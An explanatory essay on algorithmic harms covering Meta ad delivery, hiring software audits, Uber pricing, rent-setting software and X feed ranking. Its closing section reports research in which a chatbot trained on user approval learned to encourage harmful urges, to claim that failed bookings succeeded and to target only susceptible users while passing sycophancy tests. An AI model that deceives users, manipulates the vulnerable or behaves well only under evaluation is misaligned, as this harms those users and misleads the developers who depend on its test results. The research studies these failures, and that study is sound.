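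The skew can be useful to advertisers. *Into the Unknown*, a 2026 audit of a campaign for small-business owners, cites work by Baumann and colleagues on groups that respond to adverts at different rates, and notes that equal delivery to such groups would make the system perform worse even if its predictions were perfectly accurate. But employers want good applicants, and clicks are only a proxy for that. A woman who would have been an excellent lumber worker may never hear of the vacancy, and the employer loses her application too.

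### Meta's settlement and the rulings in Europe

In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US government. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. This system compares the mix of people who see a housing advert with the mix of people who could have seen it, and adjusts the bids to bring the two closer. If men account for half of the eligible audience's views of all adverts but 40% of the views of a housing advert, the variance is 10%. Meta had to keep the variance by sex below 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, and the variance by race below 10% for 81% of them.

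Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying 36 pairs of identical adverts for products such as golf, hair care and university courses. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. In all 18 tests that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the label and below 10% with it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it from the average result of the labelled adverts, which biases the results in the system's favour. Still, with the label, adverts for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women reached audiences with similar racial mixes, which would be hard to explain if the system did nothing.

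Because of the adjustment, the labelled adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of the six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both comparison groups saw the advert. The settlement allows this because it measures balance by views instead of people. If 100 men see an advert once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the advert counts as perfectly balanced.

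The targets also give every advert the same weight, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues illustrated the problem with a sample of political adverts, whose budgets probably follow a similar pattern to those of the adverts the targets cover. In that sample, the largest 19% of adverts accounted for 79% of all views, and Meta could exempt all of them and still meet its 81% target for race. The researchers did not find that Meta does this. They also tried an alternative called budget-splitting, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost to the advertiser, so fairness did not require the loss of reach.

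Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but it had little effect on them in this test. The audience for the hair product was 60% to 65% Black without a label, 55% to 60% when the researchers labelled the advert as a job or credit advert, and 43% to 44% when they labelled it as housing. The test covered only one product and a few audiences, but the gap between the labels is large. Meta has no legally binding target for job and credit adverts, and the Justice Department announced court oversight for housing adverts only until 27 June 2026.

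In Europe, the campaign group Global Witness has bought adverts for real jobs without targeting either sex. In one test, according to the group, 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation took similar results from France and the Netherlands to the Dutch human rights institute. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the institute ruled in February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex. The tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. Meta conceded that its software can use data on sex. This legal rule helps outsiders, who cannot see inside the system, because it puts the burden of explanation on the company, which can.

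France's rights watchdog reached the same conclusion in October 2025 and gave Meta three months to report what it would do about job adverts, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said in the LexisNexis copy of the story.

Meta has also pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job, housing or credit adverts by sex. That is a good answer to complaints about advertisers, but it doesn't address these tests, in which the skew appeared even though the advertiser had targeted men and women alike.

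In another American case, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, alleges that Meta steers adverts for for-profit colleges towards Black users and adverts for public colleges towards white ones. In July 2025 a court in Washington refused to dismiss the suit, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising* by the Washington Lawyers' Committee, which represents the Center. The ruling does not decide whether the allegation is true.

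### Hiring software that passes in aggregate

Researchers have long tested employers with invented applicants. In the largest American study, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 big companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. Researchers can't tell from such a test whether a person or a program rejected an applicant. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran the same kind of test directly on AI models that screen résumés and found many of the familiar disparities by sex and race, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026).

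Changing the name on a résumé can't test hiring software that doesn't read résumés. The vendor pymetrics, for example, has applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each job, it trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model therefore uses similarity to current employees' gameplay as its proxy for a good applicant.

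*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is an independent audit but not a purely outside one, because it uses records from the vendor, pymetrics. The agreement for obtaining the records gave the company no power to edit or block the research. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. On average, pymetrics advised against 42% of applications. Employers made the final decision, but with about 2,400 applications per position, they were unlikely to look at the ones it advised against.

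American regulators use the four-fifths rule to spot possible discrimination. They divide one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, and a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation if the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. The company's own researchers had earlier reported a pass on the same basis.

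A hiring tool can pass on average but fail for particular jobs. Suppose a vendor screens for ten jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. It recommends 60 people from each group for nine of the jobs, but 60 white applicants and 30 Black applicants for the tenth. The ratio of Black to white recommendations is 0.95 overall (570 to 600) but 0.5 for the tenth job.

When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3% failed it for Asian applicants, compared with 0.5% for white applicants. For Black applicants, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions failed, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Because some of the failing positions attracted many applicants, the failing positions together received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the software had recommended both groups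 at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

These figures are corrected for the failures expected by chance when testing hundreds of positions. Without that correction, the share of positions failing for Black applicants would be 17.6%. A bigger uncertainty is that most applicants didn't give their race. The researchers think this makes their totals too low, partly because they had to leave out positions with too little data. They are probably right about the totals, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who state their race perform differently from those who don't.

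The vendor tries to remove bias from each model before using it, and outside researchers it funded found that seven models had been trained with a constraint meant to do this. Such a constraint doesn't guarantee equal results among the people who later apply. A tool that fails the four-fifths rule isn't necessarily illegal, since an employer can defend a test that the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the applicants would have done the job, so they couldn't tell whether a fairer model would have served employers equally well.

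They recommend that auditors test each position separately. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but the worked example in its official rules appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. An employer could therefore follow the city's example and never learn that its software fails the test for a particular position.

Pymetrics reuses the results of its games for 330 days, so one bad session can count against an applicant at many companies. Of the people in the study who applied for ten positions, pymetrics advised against 4% every time, a higher share than would be expected if each decision were independent. In Kline and colleagues' data, by contrast, rejections by different employers looked independent.

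That comparison is weaker than it seems, because Kline and colleagues wrote their invented applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one can expect repeated rejection even from employers with nothing in common. The researchers who tested the vendor's models also ran 939 applicants through 495 of them, and even the least successful applicant got a recommendation from 52. An applicant like that might still have to apply very widely to get one.

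The best-known legal test of such software is a case against a different vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Other plaintiffs have since joined, and Workday is contesting the case. The judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do themselves. In June 2026 the judge was still considering whether Workday could also be liable under Californian law (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). These rulings concern who can be sued, and at that stage no court had found that the software discriminated against anyone. The pymetrics study doesn't help settle whether it did, because it covers another company's product.

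### Uber drivers' pay before and after dynamic pricing

Women who miss a job advert lose out to men, but in pay and pricing the operator is more likely to gain. Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare from its British drivers, 20% at first and later 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, under which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Drivers can't see what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask.

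For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) collected the records of 258 drivers, covering 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and obtained the records using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them.

| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
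|---|---|---|
| Driver's hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Driver's hourly pay, not counting waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean cut | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median cut | 25% | 29% |
| Fares minus drivers' pay, per hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

(The pay figures allow for inflation and compare the year before the change with the year after. They don't deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel.)

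Before this study, the press reported that Uber's cut could be as high as 47%. Uber replied that this was not true of weekly averages and that its cut had "remained stable for many years". The mean in the table supports Uber's reply, but the amount left over after paying drivers rose by 38%, because Uber now takes a larger percentage of expensive fares than of cheap ones.

For example, a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £40. With a fixed cut of 25%, Uber keeps £12.50. If it instead takes 10% of the cheap fare and 40% of the expensive one, its average cut is still 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50. Both descriptions are accurate, but the average percentage conceals where the money went. (Uber calculates its cut differently from the researchers, subtracting passengers' discounts and some fees, so its published figures won't match theirs exactly.)

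The 38% figure needs some caution. Drivers' records lacked usable fare data for the year before dynamic pricing, so the earlier period runs from January 2020 to February 2022 and includes the pandemic. Prices in Britain also rose sharply between the two periods, so inflation would explain part of the increase unless the figures are adjusted for it.

Dynamic pricing clearly changed how Uber splits fares, because the split was fixed before. The fall in hourly pay is harder to attribute to it. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many new drivers, and sharing the work among more people would reduce hourly pay under any formula. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the study spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. Uber doesn't pay for waiting time, so it has little financial reason to limit the number of drivers on the road.

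Of the 114 drivers with records for both the year before and the year after, 21 earned more per hour and 93 earned less. The group's average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Because the comparison follows the same people, less skilled newcomers cannot explain the fall. But the drivers were all volunteers, from a workforce of about 100,000, and those whose pay had dropped may have been keener to take part.

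Drivers also became less able to judge which work was worth taking. The researchers trained models to predict the pay for a trip from details such as its distance and time of day. Models trained on 2022 data were very inaccurate for 2023 trips, while those trained on 2023 data worked well for 2024. Experienced drivers may therefore be able to relearn the system if Uber doesn't change it again.

American data point to a similar gap between fares and pay, but don't allow a clean before-and-after comparison. *FairFare* (2025) collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers over nearly eight years. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, and drivers received $13.60 before tips, or 55%. Some of the rest goes on fees, so the company doesn't keep all of it.

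### Landlords who share rent-setting software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to many large American landlords. In 2024 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that landlords used the software to coordinate rents by pooling private data about their competitors. Merrick Garland, then attorney general, said the software let landlords "share confidential, competitively sensitive information and align their rents", as *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) reports. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes the alleged arrangement as a hub and spokes, in which landlords coordinate through a common adviser without having to talk to one another.

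Suppose two landlords own similar buildings and each charge $1,500 a month. If only one raises the rent to $1,600, tenants move to the other building and leave flats empty, but if both raise it, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go. An adviser who knows both landlords' rents and vacancies, and recommends $1,600 to each, removes most of the risk that one will raise the rent alone, so both gain at the tenants' expense.

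*Algorithmic Collusion or Competition* (2023) cites several studies, including one by Calder-Wang and Kim, in which companies that adopted pricing algorithms tended to have higher prices that moved more closely together. This evidence of coordination is only suggestive, because landlords may buy the software in places where demand is already rising. The software may also help each landlord forecast demand, which could raise rents without any coordination.

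A study of petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024) helps separate these explanations. Pricing software raised profit margins only where a station had a competitor, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). Better forecasting should have helped isolated stations too, so the result suggests that the software weakened competition. The same may not hold for flats, because tenants can't switch landlords as easily as drivers can switch petrol stations.

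*Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) studied American cities and found that the rent increases associated with landlords' use of such software appeared to fall disproportionately on minority renters. The study doesn't establish that coordination through the software caused the increases.

Even proof that software raised rents wouldn't establish an unlawful agreement. *Learning to Charge More* models firms that each run their own algorithm and see only their own profits and everyone's public prices. The algorithms still learn to charge more than they would under competition, and American law generally permits this when the firms haven't communicated. San Francisco has avoided the problem of proof by banning the use of algorithms to set rents.

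Rents in a strong market are consistent with software that maximises either each landlord's revenue separately or all its clients' revenue together. Rents and vacancies in a weak market might help distinguish the two, because a landlord acting alone would usually cut the rent to fill empty flats, while coordinated landlords could leave them empty to keep rents up. But a landlord acting alone might also leave a flat empty while waiting for a better tenant, so even this evidence would be open to dispute.

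Uber's trip records have the same limitation. They show that drivers now get a smaller share of expensive fares, and that Uber pays them more than the passenger's fare on some cheap trips. Software that simply maximised Uber's income could produce that pattern, but so could software that used expensive trips to subsidise cheap ones and attract more passengers. Meta, unusually, has disclosed the general formula for its advert auction, so researchers can trace a skewed audience back to the predictions and prices that produced it.

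## Experiments and audits on engagement-ranked feeds

X, known as Twitter until July 2023, has gone further than Meta by publishing the numbers in its ranking formula. Its users can also switch between a ranked feed and a chronological one, which lets outside researchers run experiments that nobody could run on a hospital's risk score, because patients can't choose how the hospital ranks them.

### How a feed scores a post

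When someone opens the app, software gathers a pool of posts and predicts how likely that person is to like each one, reply to it, share it and so on. It then combines the predictions into a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ,

where each p is the predicted chance of one action and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10.

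| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 |

The insult wins, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

X's real weights would also rank the insult above the photo. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that in 2023 a reply counted for 13.5, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. In August 2026, X published weights that cut the reply to 5. With the 2023 weights, the photo would score 0.185 and the insult 0.695. With the 2026 weights, they would score 0.10 and 0.27. The photo would come first only if a reply counted for less than one and a half likes.

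There are sensible reasons to give replies a high weight. They are much rarer than likes, so with equal weights they would barely affect the ranking, and writing one takes more effort than tapping a heart. X's software also predicts some actions that count against a post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's guide to the 2026 code, puts the weight of a report to moderators at −234. If there were one chance in a thousand that this user would report the insult, its score would fall from 0.27 to 0.036, and the photo would win after all. (The weights apply to predictions about one viewer. A report by someone else doesn't take 234 off the post's score.)

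The formula shows what the company rewards, but not which posts end up in anyone's feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the 2023 release left out the trained models and the data behind them, partly to protect users' privacy. Outsiders therefore can't work out why a particular post reached a particular person. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports similar complaints from researchers about a second release in January 2026. Finding out what the ranking selects requires collecting people's feeds.

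### What the ranking selected in February 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, shown in random order. The table gives the ranked feed's average answer minus the chronological feed's, in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied for the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

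| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Distance from the political centre | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

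The results were broadly similar when the researchers used GPT-4, a language model, to judge the tweets' anger and hostility. This makes it less likely that the readers were simply misjudging tweets from people they disagreed with.

The last two rows concern the gap between stated and revealed preferences. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so judged by their behaviour, they preferred it. When asked, users rated its tweets only slightly higher overall and its political tweets lower. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to users' stated preferences. This is fair for the political tweets but too strong for the feed as a whole, which users slightly preferred.

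The comparison controls for users' choice of whom to follow, but the two feeds differed in both the order of tweets and the accounts they came from. In 2023 about half the candidates for the ranked feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, so some of the extra anger may have come from strangers' tweets rather than from the order of the feed. The study also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

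Ranking also affects the chronological feed used as the baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and people who post learn to write what spreads. If these effects had made both feeds angrier, the study would understate the total effect of ranking.

The figures describe Twitter as it was in February 2023. X has since replaced the model that makes the predictions and lowered the weight on replies. The tab for followed accounts may also no longer be chronological by default. PostEverywhere, a software vendor and not a strong source, says that X has sorted that tab by predicted engagement since November 2025, with chronological order as an option.

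### Replies, anger and interest

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined why what people see on X differs from what they want. They surveyed 715 American X users about their values in September and October 2024, then scored the posts in each person's feeds on the same 19 values, including humility and hedonism. Posts that clashed with a person's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

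The clash showed up mainly in replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that only 6.8% of participants' interactions were replies, but that these often went to posts that offended the person's values. When someone argues with a politician they despise, the software predicts more replies to similar posts, and because it gives replies a high weight, it ranks those posts near the top.

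The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch. But X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed the explanation, writing in response to the study that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Bier also wrote that a change in July 2026 had reduced such posts by an order of magnitude, though this estimate is a former executive's account of a change at the company. The change gave extra weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. Bier called it a "15x boost", but according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

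Li and Gao take nearly the opposite view, classing replies as thoughtful and likes and reposts as impulsive. Their data partly support this. Among tweets from the 2024 election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the replies, reposts and quotes on tweets that linked to unreliable sources, compared with 46% on tweets that linked to reliable ones. Both views can be correct, because a reply may be a careful question or an angry outburst. Both kinds of reply get the same weight, so a company that lowers it to reduce anger also gives less credit to careful questions. In Li and Gao's simulation of X, the 2026 weights did not significantly change the advantage of unreliable sources.

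People's clicks can also diverge from their stated wishes even when they aren't angry. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that a rating service considered unreliable. The participants arranged a feed for an imaginary person, which they found more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement, and its sources were more reliable. The study excluded people whose choices matched their stated wishes, so the interviews help explain the gap but can't establish how common it is. People may also choose more virtuously for someone else than they would for themselves when tired.

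### An audit without human users

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the November 2024 election. A language model controlled each account and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The accounts' ranked feeds contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than their chronological feeds. None of the accounts wrote a reply, so their own replies can't explain the difference. The ranking may have drawn on how other people engaged with the same posts.

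The accounts came in 14 types, each with a fixed personality and political outlook based on census and survey data. Within a type, the researchers changed only the age, gender or location shown to X. Because the accounts' behavioural instructions stayed the same, the researchers could separate X's response to a person's apparent identity from its response to what that person does, which is almost impossible with human users.

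On average, these details made little difference. They sometimes mattered for particular types of account, in varying directions, and such results were about twice as common as chance would produce. Roughly half of them could therefore be flukes, so they are better evidence that X responds to identity at all than of how it treats any one group. The political finding is clearer. The ranking promoted right-leaning posts to both left- and right-leaning accounts, and it reduced left-leaning posts for the right-leaning ones. However, artificial users only approximate real ones, and an account that never reacts angrily will probably get a different feed from one that does.

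### Switching the ranking on and off

A feed full of anger may not change its readers' opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested whether X's ranked feed did so in an experiment with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. At the start, 76% of them used the ranked feed, the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks.

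This amounted to two experiments, one testing the effect of turning the ranking on and the other the effect of turning it off. The table covers the people who started with the chronological feed.

| Outcome after about seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
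| Held negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

These shifts are modest, at about four to seven people in every hundred, and seem to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents. On an index of all the political questions, switching the ranking on moved people to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, while switching it off moved them by an insignificant 0.02. The group whose ranking was switched off was three times as large as the other, so a shortage of participants can't explain the difference. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty, their dislike of the other party or their well-being.

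Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. People who switched the ranking on began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. At the end of the experiment, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Someone who has spent years on the ranked feed may already follow the accounts it promotes, and would still follow them after switching it off.

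This explanation is plausible but not certain. The people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated than the rest, and more likely to be white. Adjusting for those differences didn't change the result, but the two groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they liked to control what they saw.

### Why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no change in attitudes

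In a large study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues, with Meta's cooperation, moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 US election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes.

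The X and Meta experiments do not contradict each other, because people on both companies' platforms who gave up the ranked feed kept their opinions. Only the X experiment also tested the opposite switch, so we can't tell from these studies whether turning the ranking on would change the views of a Facebook user who had avoided it.

The results from Milli and colleagues are also compatible with the others, because their study measured a more fleeting reaction. Participants reported how they felt about the other side straight after reading each tweet, whereas Guess and colleagues asked about general attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. A tweet can irritate someone briefly without changing their general view of the other side. Party loyalties and feelings about the other party are also harder to shift than opinions about current news, which may be why Gauthier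 and colleagues found an effect only on those opinions. But another team did change feelings about the other party by moving hostile posts up or down people's feeds on X.

The platforms' rankings may also differ. X's ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023, and an earlier study found a similar tilt on Twitter well before Elon Musk bought it. If another company's ranking promoted both sides equally, it could push conservatives right and liberals left without changing the average.

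None of these experiments can measure how writers would adapt if a whole platform changed its ranking. During an experiment, politicians and journalists keep writing for the ranked feed that most users see, and both the treatment and control groups read those posts. A null result is therefore much more useful to a user deciding whether to change a setting than to a regulator considering a change to the whole platform.

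### Who gains and who loses

The operator's gain is the best documented. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 82% of those who switched the ranking on used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Ordinary users get more entertainment and tweets they like slightly better on average, but also more anger and political posts they would rather not see. The lack of any effect on well-being suggests that the average user loses little, although a minority could still lose a lot.

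News publishers lose far more. Gauthier and colleagues recorded what kinds of account supplied the posts in each feed.

| Source of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal and conservative outlets both lost more than half their share. Users had chosen to follow these outlets, and the experiment didn't change how many they followed, so the ranking reduced how much publishers reached an audience they already had. Part of the loss may be fair, however, because a chronological feed favours anyone who posts constantly, as many newsrooms do, and almost any other ranking would give them less space. The 2026 code explicitly penalises repeated posts by the same author, so a second post keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps about 44%.

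People who react a lot gain influence over what everyone else sees. To study this, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site for *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). Participants chose an article from a ranked list of ten and could then highlight it, as they might like or share a post. Clicks and highlights raised an article's position for later visitors. In the model's strongest setting, a click is worth 1 point and a click with a highlight is worth 101. If 40 moderates click on a moderate article without highlighting it, and one person with extreme views clicks on and highlights an extreme article, the extreme article leads by 101 points to 40.

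People with extreme views highlighted articles more often, so the articles they favoured rose in the ranking and moderates began to click on them. The version with highlights and a separate list for each political camp led people to more extreme and polarised articles than a version that counted only clicks and gave everyone the same list. The experiment changed both features together, so only the researchers' simulations can separate their effects. The experiment tracked clicks and did not measure whether people's beliefs changed.

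Heavy users are also more exposed to whatever the ranking promotes. Gauthier and colleagues included only people who used X at least several times a month, and they expect smaller effects for people who rarely open it. In Epstein and colleagues' study, Democrats received more posts that clashed with their values than Republicans did. The researchers don't know whether this is because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are more likely to argue with it.

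These studies measure harm least for the people whom hostile posts attack, though they may be the worst affected. Ranking posts by what users say they want wouldn't necessarily help these people. Milli and colleagues built an alternative feed from the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less hostile overall than Twitter's feed, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The alternative feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a larger pool might have offered more civil ones. Still, readers may sincerely want to see their opponents insulted, and if so, ranking by either clicks or stated preferences won't protect those opponents.

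### How feeds compare with scores for care and audits

A feed can have the same kind of label bias as the health-care score. If Democrats on X tend to reply in anger and Republicans in agreement, then when each is shown a post with the same predicted chance of a reply, the Democrat is more likely to find it unwelcome.

Posts compete for a limited number of places in a feed, much as patients do in a care programme. In the 2026 code, a few thousand candidates compete each time someone opens the feed, 50 remain after scoring and 35 appear. In Li and Gao's data from the 2024 election, the top tenth of tweets received 98% of all views. Position also matters among the posts shown, so a newspaper that drops down the ranking loses readers to whoever replaces it. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) showed people ten articles in random order. The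 top article got 17.8% of the clicks and the bottom one got 7.8%.

Readers don't compete for posts the way patients compete for hospital places, because two people can read the same post. X could give Democrats a feed they liked better without taking anything from Republicans. A reader's complaint is therefore usually against the operator, which profits from attention the reader regrets giving, rather than against other readers.

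A good feed is also harder to define. Obermeyer and colleagues could check a health score against blood tests, and most people would agree that a sicker patient has a stronger claim to help. Feed researchers have to rely on surveys, and someone's considered opinion of a post isn't obviously a better guide to its value than the fact that they read it to the end. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), the order of feeds that participants had arranged by their own values had no correlation with the order of their engagement-ranked feeds. This shows that the two standards disagree, but not which one the operator should use.

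Unlike benefit claimants, users of a feed have some control, because they can unfollow an account, mark a post as unwelcome or choose the chronological feed. But three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment were on the default feed when it began, and the results suggest that leaving it later does little to reverse its political effects. People targeted by hostile posts have no setting that keeps those posts out of other people's feeds, and closing their own accounts doesn't do so either.

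## Training chatbots on user approval

Training a chatbot on users' approval changes what it tells them, because it composes a new answer for each person. Engagement-based ranking can only choose among posts people have already written.

### How approval becomes a reward

A chatbot is built on a language model, software that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, does this. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals rate each answer, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

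Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can be one of these signals. Developers can also use people's ratings to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict how much people would like each new answer. Continued use can matter later, when a company gives different versions of the chatbot to different users and releases the one that brings people back most often. This selection optimises for return visits even if no model was trained on them.

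Companies have good commercial reasons to want this feedback, since it is free and satisfied users come back. But users can approve of answers that don't benefit them, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain why in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. People like answers that support what they already think. They also rate an answer within seconds, while bad advice may take weeks to cause harm, and they can't see everything the chatbot does on their behalf.

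### Finding the susceptible few

Williams and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns when approval is its only reward. Other language models, rather than people, played the users and rated the replies, starting from about 128,000 generated situations. In some, a person told a chatbot therapist about an urge to drink, gamble or steal. In others, a customer asked for a booking but the booking software failed, someone wondered whether to try something risky, or a user asked a loaded political question.

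The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the researchers collected its conversations, picked out the best- and worst-rated ones, and trained it to produce more replies like the first and fewer like the second. Then they repeated the process with the updated model. (The method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs data because it doesn't need two competing answers to the same prompt.)

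Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged people to give in to their urges. The booking assistant told customers that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users sensible and left as few as 2% who approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to give such encouragement to those users and good advice to the rest. It could tell the two groups apart because each conversation came with background on the user, like the notes a commercial chatbot's memory feature keeps. It still targeted the susceptible users when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

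Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of ordinary users approve of sound advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while among the susceptible 2% of users, 30% approve of sound advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement. Training on approval would then favour giving harmful encouragement only to the susceptible users.

| What the chatbot does | Average approval | Harmful answers |
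|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 69.2% | 0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% | 100% |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 70.4% | 2% |

The last policy scores highest by barely a point, but training reinforces any gain, however small. A developer tracking average approval would see a slight improvement. One who counted harmful answers would find few, because harm to a minority of users barely shows in an average, and none if the test questions gave no clues about who was asking.

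Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through public tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. With 2% of users susceptible, the models scored no differently than before training. Even the models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored no worse.

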